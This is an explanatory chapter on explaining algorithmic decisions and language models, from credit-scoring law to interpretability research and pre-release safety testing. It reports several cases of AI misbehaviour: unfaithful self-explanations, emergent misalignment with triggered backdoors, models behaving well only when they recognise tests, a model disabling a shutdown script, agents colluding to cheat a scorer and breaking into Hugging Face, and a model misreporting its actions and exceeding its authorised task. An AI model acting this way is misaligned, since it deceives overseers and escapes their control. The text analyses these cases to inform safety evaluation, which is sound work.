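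In a 2021 reply, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that some situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people. One possible justification is scale. A bank officer who dislikes an accent may handle 300 applications a year, and an applicant he refuses can try another officer. A bank that uses one model for 300,000 applications repeats any fault in it across all of them. Another possible justification is that people know roughly how other people go wrong, for instance through tiredness or prejudice, and can take precautions, but they are less likely to suspect that a model is responding to the time of day.

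A human decision-maker can also respond to facts that nobody anticipated. If an applicant explains that a court has just ordered her former husband to repay one of her debts, a loan officer can take this into account. The model can't, unless it has an input for court orders. This difference is a stronger argument for a right to human review, such as the one in Article 22, than for a more detailed explanation of the model.

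Defenders of equal standards can reply that scale also makes models easier to check. An auditor can run the same application through a model 1,000 times, changing one fact each time. A loan officer given the same test would soon recognise the file, and might behave better because he knew someone was watching. Lenders can test models cheaply and without these problems, so they have good reason to test them more thoroughly than people. It doesn't follow that each applicant should get a longer explanation from a model than from an officer.

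### Stated reasons that are not faithful

A company can appear to meet its duty to explain without giving a faithful explanation. In CK's case, an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information, or at least a proper reason for withholding it. The company provided nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, concluded that the company had done enough. According to the court that heard CK's complaint, the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if this discrepancy was real, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

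Reasons can be unfaithful even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a lender uses an opaque model to decide on loans and a second program to pick a reason for each rejection from the 20 on its standard form. The model rejects a man mainly because he applied in the evening. The form has no entry for time of day, so the program picks "short time in present job". The letter he receives is specific, prompt and in the usual wording. He stays in the job for another two years, applies again in the evening and is rejected again.

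An auditor who can run the model could catch this by changing only the man's time in the job, to ten years. If the model still refuses him, the stated reason probably isn't why he was refused. A reason that fails this test isn't always false, though, since heavy debts and a short time in a job might each be enough for a refusal. If one in ten of the lender's stated reasons is false, a random sample of 50 refusals has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of containing at least one false reason.

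A reason can also pass the test and still mislead. Suppose the lender in the earlier example starts deducting one point from evening applications. A woman with an income of €50,000 and debts of €15,000 applies in the evening and scores 10 − 4.5 − 1 = 4.5. The lender tells her that she would have been approved with an income of €52,500. This is true, since her score would then have been exactly 5. But she would also have been approved with the same finances if she had applied at noon, and the lender doesn't tell her this.

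Applicants can't usually run these tests themselves. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving CK the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the explanation fitted the results. The Vienna court worried that the right would be worthless if people couldn't verify what they were told, because any company could supply incorrect information. But a list of scores may contain trade secrets and other people's personal data. Under the 2025 ruling, an authority or court has to see that material first and decide how much of it to pass on to her.

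## How much of a language model's behaviour can be explained today?

When a language model explains how it reached an answer, the explanation may not match what happened inside the model, because it is also generated text. Researchers can check using mechanistic interpretability, in which they find patterns that recur inside the model, trace how these patterns affect one another, and alter them to see whether the output changes as expected.

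### Finding features

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position in the text, it updates a long list of numbers, layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and other layers contain neurons much like those in the digit network. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to study individually. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

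Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's internal values. It rewrites a list of values, a, as a sum of patterns called features:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern at the moment. Training looks for patterns that make this total small:

squared difference between a and the sum + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

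The penalty λ pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features account for any one list of values. In an early demonstration, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and judging what those passages have in common.

### Tracing and altering features

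Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features, to produce nearly the same outputs as the neurons from the same inputs. Features in the substitute affect one another in a simple way, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write as:

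influence of one feature on another = strength of the first × weight of the connection

Software calculates these influences for a single prompt and draws them as a graph. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to favour the answer "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from the Dallas features to "Austin".

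The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced "Sacramento".

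### How a model adds 36 and 59

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run in parallel. One is approximate. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

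The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same features and no sign that it had carried the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, because training strengthened whatever produced correct sums.

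The feature for the last digits is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is an academic citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that responds to two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Testing the model only on sums would not have revealed that the same feature helps it predict the years of journal articles.

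### Who needs the true account?

The model's false description of its method as carrying does no harm to someone who only wants the sum. An engineer can count the model's errors on all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, whatever method it uses. A child who asks how to add may even be better off being told about carrying, since she can use that method on paper.

A developer trying to fix wrong sums needs to know how the model actually adds. If the approximate calculation gave 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low. A developer who believed the model's own description would look for a fault in carrying and find none.

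The difference matters most to people who treat a model's explanation as evidence. A loan officer might ask a language model to assess an application and then to give its reasons. The addition example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that have little to do with each other, so the officer couldn't use the explanation to rule out that the model had taken a shortcut.

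Lindsey and colleagues also examined medical answers, and in one case the model's internal steps resembled a doctor's. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

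In another case, a man was tired and breathless and had swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain and gave a reasonable medical justification. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the possible diagnoses. So a doctor would have had no confirmation that the justification reflected the model's actual reasoning, even with help from specialists who had full access to the model. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tools are not good enough for people to trust medical answers without an expert.

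### How much the accounts leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, but they detected features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the other half or their method missed the plan.

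Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for a small 18-layer language model, running each by itself. The best substitute chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was more than 80% confident, so the figure for ordinary text might be higher.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for everything the substitute gets wrong. The corrected version always gives the same output as the original model, but nobody can interpret the correction. The researchers also remove the less important parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of features and other elements to a tenth and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. A trimmed graph may still contain hundreds of elements and tens of thousands of connections, so people group similar features by hand to make a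 readable diagram.

The method also takes the attention layers as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single figure for how much of the model people understand. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about the prospects for interpretability, quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

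### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a different way of reading a model's internal values. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the values at one layer would affect the model's output at that position and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts, because a single text would mix a general readiness to use a word with the needs of the moment. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

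score for each token = W × J × h

Here h is the list of values at that layer, J is the table of average effects on the final layer, and W turns the final layer's values into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

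Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the model's activity that these words describe the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning, which suggests that the words describe something the model uses. But most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the model can recall simple facts and use correct grammar without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

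The lens may be especially useful to people who evaluate models. During some safety tests, its lists included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model's internal values represented the situation as a test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had not shown. An evaluator who had seen only the original answers would have judged the model too favourably. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

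Although the findings left most of the model's activity unexplained, they also suggested a training method. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they hadn't trained that directly. When they removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

### Does each neuron have one main job?

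In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the reason for using substitutes. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models each track one main concept, so people can study them directly. He calls this a working hypothesis. He had earlier helped popularise the opposite view, partly through the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

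Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks many other apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role expands in small steps. For example, one neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

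His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. According to *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter article that quotes the essay at length, he estimates that about 90% of these values had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

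In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but *I Can See Everything* points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison is with his newer result for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the increase, but a looser standard for "one main meaning" could have contributed as well as better tools. If 70% is right, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons still have no single main meaning.

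Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A loose definition is a problem because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. The best reply is to use the description to predict new cases, as the V-shape description does when it rules out snails' shells. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions by using them to predict when a neuron will be active and to write new text that activates it. They conclude that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata is a co-author, so an independent test would carry more weight.

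Research published by Anthropic gives the hypothesis some independent support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron helps a model produce "John" in two unrelated contexts, when naming the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when naming the author of the fourth Gospel.

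Even a correct description of every neuron might not explain what the neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron that represents pointed objects but, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They add that these neurons generally represented related concepts, so people could still read how the model stored the fact. This is encouraging for facts, but a harmful plan may not have an obvious subject to search for.

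### What a high average score can hide

People often judge an explanation by how much of a model's performance it reproduces. They replace the model's internal values with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss, a standard score for errors in predicting text. One common measure is:

share recovered = (loss with values deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with values deleted − original loss)

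Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.1, and deleting the values raises it to 12. The reconstruction then recovers 9.9 of the 10 points of loss that deletion adds, or 99%. But a model with its values deleted predicts text so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well by comparison.

A small increase in loss can also mean that a model has become much less capable. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that a reconstruction might miss half, or even 90%, of a model's features while increasing the loss only slightly. Those estimates concern tools from 2024, but the problem with using loss as a measure remains. Average scores also often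 fail to distinguish features a model has learned from those a sparse autoencoder would find in a network with random weights.

Averages are least informative about rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation is completely right about ordinary prompts and completely wrong about one prompt in 10,000:

average = 0.9999 × 100% + 0.0001 × 0% = 99.99%

An explanation that scores 99.9% could therefore be wrong about all of these rare prompts and nine times as many others. If people send the model a million prompts a day, about 100 will be rare ones. An evaluator who checks the explanation on 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of seeing none of the rare ones.

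An explanation's failures on rare prompts hardly matter to an engineer who wants to make a model faster and needs to know which parts contribute most to its output. But they matter a great deal to someone looking for a hidden instruction that makes a model write unsafe code, because that behaviour may occur only on rare prompts. She would learn more from testing the explanation on prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour than from raising its average score.

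### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors reported an effect in language models that the field had not predicted, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The examples concerned only code, but the resulting model also gave dangerous advice on other subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The political drift after training on financial advice, described earlier, is a milder example of narrow training with broad effects.

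The researchers found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, and confirmed it by asking questions and reading the answers. Two variations helped them understand it. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, and the broad effect disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter. In the other, they trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found little wrong.

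OpenAI researchers offered an explanation within months. In June 2025, they used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active was normally strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model made the answers misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's answers. The fine-tuning had apparently made the model draw on a type of character it had learned from its training text. This explains why the effect spread beyond code, but it doesn't let developers predict which other training examples will cause it.

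The same researchers found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misalignment. A developer could have tried this without knowing about the feature, although the feature does provide something to monitor during training. Another remedy follows more directly from the security-class experiment, in which researchers changed the apparent intention in the training examples and observed how the model's answers changed, without needing a map of its features. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

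## Must developers understand a general-purpose model before they release it?

Anthropic's researchers removed most of the cheating model's other misbehaviour without mapping what had gone wrong inside it. Whether developers need to understand more than this before releasing a model depends on how much they can learn from testing one that people use for almost anything.

London's proposal to validate each model for a particular use suits a network that only reads chest X-rays, because a hospital can test it on a sample of the patients it will scan. Nobody can collect such a sample for a general-purpose model. The same model may draft a will and, as an agent, change files on a company's server. Users invent new tasks after its release, and some of them look for prompts that make it misbehave. Unlike an X-ray network, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

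### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 independent trials of a model and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰

When p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 5%. A higher failure rate would have made it even less likely to see no failures, so 1 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For large numbers of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The table shows how many failures per day the bound would allow if people used the model 10 million times a day.

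| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but after 30,000 clean trials the developer still can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. That would be an excellent result for spelling mistakes but a terrible one if each failure wiped a company's records. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials. Checking those outputs by hand, at a minute each, would take about 250 years of full-time work.

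The trials also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 300 prompts and reworded each one 100 times, a model that handles one version will probably handle the other 99 too. The 30,000 trials might then provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which would put the bound near 1 in 100.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose that 2% of uses are long tasks in which the model operates other software, that it fails at one in 50 of them, and that the developer tested only short questions. The developer would have seen no failures, but the model would fail 4,000 times a day (2% of 10 million, divided by 50), four times what the bound seemed to allow. Random trials are even less informative when people look for a model's weaknesses, because once one person finds a prompt that makes the model fail, thousands of others can copy it.

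A developer might reply that a limited release is the best test. The developer could offer the model to 1% of users and watch 100,000 real uses a day. After 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in a million, or up to ten failures a day once everyone had access. This plan is sensible if somebody notices each failure and can repair the damage. It works badly for a failure that is catastrophic the first time, or for one that stays hidden, such as a security flaw that the model writes into a customer's program.

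### Models that recognise a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

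Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal numerical values that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use. Steering suppressed only part of the recognition, so the rate without any recognition might be higher. Steering also altered the model, which might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size would help to separate these possibilities. Even so, the result showed that nobody could take the 0% at face value, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

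Test recognition also weakens the evidence about rare failures. If a model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 provide any evidence about its behaviour in use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or up to 10,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, passing them all puts no bound on its failure rate in use.

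### Amodei's case for looking inside

Amodei compares testing a model for deceit with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it would be foolish to rely on it. He argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms that might produce it. They struggle to rule out jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, for the same reason. They can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and there are far too many possible prompts to try.

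He hopes that interpretability will provide something like a brain scan, very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after prescribing a drug. In an early trial of the idea, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew there was something to find. A developer who finds nothing before a release has to decide whether the model is sound or the search missed a problem.

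Amodei doesn't ask developers to wait for a complete account. In 2025 he bet that the scan of a model's internals would work reliably within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Much work remained, since researchers had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more.

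At that stage, he also opposed a law mandating these scans, because nobody could say what it should require companies to do. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two might give democracies time to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems.

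Amodei's argument is much more convincing about deceit than about ordinary mistakes. Developers can count ordinary mistakes, such as wrong dates, without knowing what causes them. But more checking of the same kind can't show whether a model behaves well only when someone is checking.

### Is a mechanistic account possible?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should stop counting on a mechanistic account of how models work. They see language models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that following every neuron in a model will work any better.

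Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If so short an account could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. An explanation can describe the model's general patterns, but only by leaving out unusual cases, and the dangers are often in those cases.

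They also point to the poor record of attempts to understand models. Researchers studying the language model BERT found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but with a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts accounted for the model's performance less well.

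The argument about length, like Rudin's case against post hoc explanations, is weaker when the question is narrow. Whether a model represents the fact that it is in a test can have a short, true answer, however large the model is. For Sonnet 4.5, that answer changed how people should interpret the test results.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one associated with honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he has a stake in its success. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 was very similar. It supports their claim that safety research can make progress without a mechanistic account, but it is also a reason to examine a model's internals.

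### Several imperfect checks

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for advanced AI. He still accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers want to hear. But he thinks people who make this argument apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and a lenient one to interpretability, which also has serious problems. Its tools make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily show that they haven't just missed it. It is unclear whether they would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to show this.

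He doubts that either approach can provide high reliability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He says he isn't very confident in this forecast, because it depends on research nobody has done yet.

Nanda recommends using several imperfect checks together. Some use the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. A second model can read this text for signs of bad intent, and testers can edit it so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested. Testers can also put the same questions to many copies of a model to look for inconsistencies, and set traps that give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

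An example shows why the checks should be of different kinds. Suppose each check detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. If two checks miss different models, with no connection between their failures, both will miss a dangerous model only 4% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Five such checks would together exceed the 99.9% standard if they failed independently. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising every test, they would still miss 20% of dangerous models. So interpretability can be valuable even if it is no more reliable than a behavioural test, as long as it fails in different cases. Nanda thinks this is one of its main uses, though he would probably start by monitoring the chain of thought for the first generation of very powerful systems.

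Nanda's position leaves developers with an uncomfortable choice between not building superintelligence, releasing it without fully reliable safeguards, and hoping that AI researchers discover better ones. Amodei could reply that this makes progress in interpretability more urgent. Nanda agrees that interpretability research should continue, but disagrees that developers should expect it to provide near-certainty.

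### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

In late 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how models work. It now chooses a practical problem and measures whether a method helps solve it. The team changed its approach partly because it had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal values, but found it hard to tell how useful a given improvement was.

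Practical tests gave clearer results. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows about a particular person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, such as signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognized it was being tested, simple steering worked at least as well.

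In another investigation, the team used no interpretability tools. A model solving maths problems on a computer received a warning that a shutdown would happen before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling the shutdown program, and sometimes it did, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like an AI system resisting human control.

The researchers began by reading the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggested that the model was confused because it had two instructions and could not follow both. A chain of thought can misrepresent what drives a model's behaviour, so they tested this explanation by changing the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then complied every time. An evaluator who had only counted the incidents would have seen the same resistance, but could not have told whether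 it came from a dangerous tendency or from badly written instructions.

Practical tests can also mislead. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector might score very well on a benchmark by catching models that openly write "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team concedes that research without an immediate purpose sometimes produces the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team changed direction because of a judgement about where researchers can help most in the next few years, which doesn't prove that a fuller account is impossible.

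### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

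In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating.

Different reasons for the attack would have called for different remedies.

| Possible reason for the attack | Remedy suited to it | Remedy that would miss the cause |
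|---|---|---|
| The agents were pursuing a high score by any available means | Stop rewarding successful cheating in training, and make scorers harder to fool | Hiding the answers more carefully |
| The instructions didn't make clear what was off limits | State the limits and which instruction takes priority | Retraining the model to be less aggressive in general |
| The agents were pursuing damage for its own sake | Withhold the model and find out where the tendency came from | A better scorer |

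Greenblatt's account points to the first reason. Greenblatt also explains the attack by what the agents were trying to achieve, the kind of higher-level explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. OpenAI could use this explanation to start redesigning its tests and training without needing a description of any neuron.

But knowing the agents' aim isn't enough to identify the training that made them pursue it so strongly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. METR also wants them to check whether the planned remedies would reliably deal with the cause. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that outside researchers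 would need deep access to the company's systems.

OpenAI could also try to contain its agents better. A secure barrier stops an agent whether it is chasing a score or is confused. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a later incident in which another agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. If barriers keep having gaps, developers have a stronger reason to find out why agents look for them.

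### Stopping a release without knowing the cause

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* says it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

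OpenAI made this decision before it knew why the model had got worse, and Digital Trends reports that it still planned to investigate the cause. A developer can be justified in holding back a model that fails its tests even when nobody can explain the failures, but it may need more than good test results to justify a release.

Some invented figures show how this asymmetry arises. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. A dangerous model fails the tests 60% of the time, because it recognises many of them, and a safe model fails 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

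(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

Failing raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 75%, but passing lowers it only to about 10%. Delaying a safe model loses revenue and some months of useful work, which is usually less serious than releasing a dangerous one.

A failed test doesn't always mean that a model is unsafe to release, though. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated exercises, the model attacked software suppliers without permission in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being explicitly told that any target not on a list was out of bounds, so unclear instructions can't explain all of these attacks.

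The institute ran these exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the released product would behave this way. It also noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but a model might behave worse if it treats an attack as harmless because the target isn't real. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. A developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know if it would attack a real company, which can't be determined from the 29.2% rate.

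OpenAI needs to understand more to repair GPT-6.1 Astra than it did to withhold it. The model had improved in that it was less likely to leave a task unfinished, but Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. If the same training made the model both more persistent and more likely to exceed its limits, simply penalising it for exceeding them might make it give up too easily again. If the two changes had separate causes, OpenAI might be able to correct the second without affecting the first.

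### Fixes that AI researchers find

Developers may soon leave much of this repair work to AI systems. Nanda thinks many automated researchers could change the prospects for interpretability in ways he can't predict, for instance by examining every feature in a model one at a time. Automated researchers could also reduce a model's failures by trial and error, without helping anyone understand it better.

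Suppose automated researchers try 1,000 changes to a model's training and test each version on the same 500 prompts. The original model misbehaves on 8% of them and the best new version on 1%. Some of the improvement may be luck, because even if none of the changes had any effect, the best of 1,000 versions would probably misbehave on only about 4%. The developer can check for this by testing the best version on new prompts, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

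Fresh prompts won't help if the winning version has become better at recognising tests. Automated researchers that keep whichever version fails least often may select for this ability, since it lowers the measured failure rate as effectively as better behaviour does. The developer would have to test the model with the recognition suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, or watch how it behaves in real use. If the failure rate stays near 1%, the change has probably improved the model's behaviour, but if it returns to 8%, the change has mostly made the model better at recognising tests.
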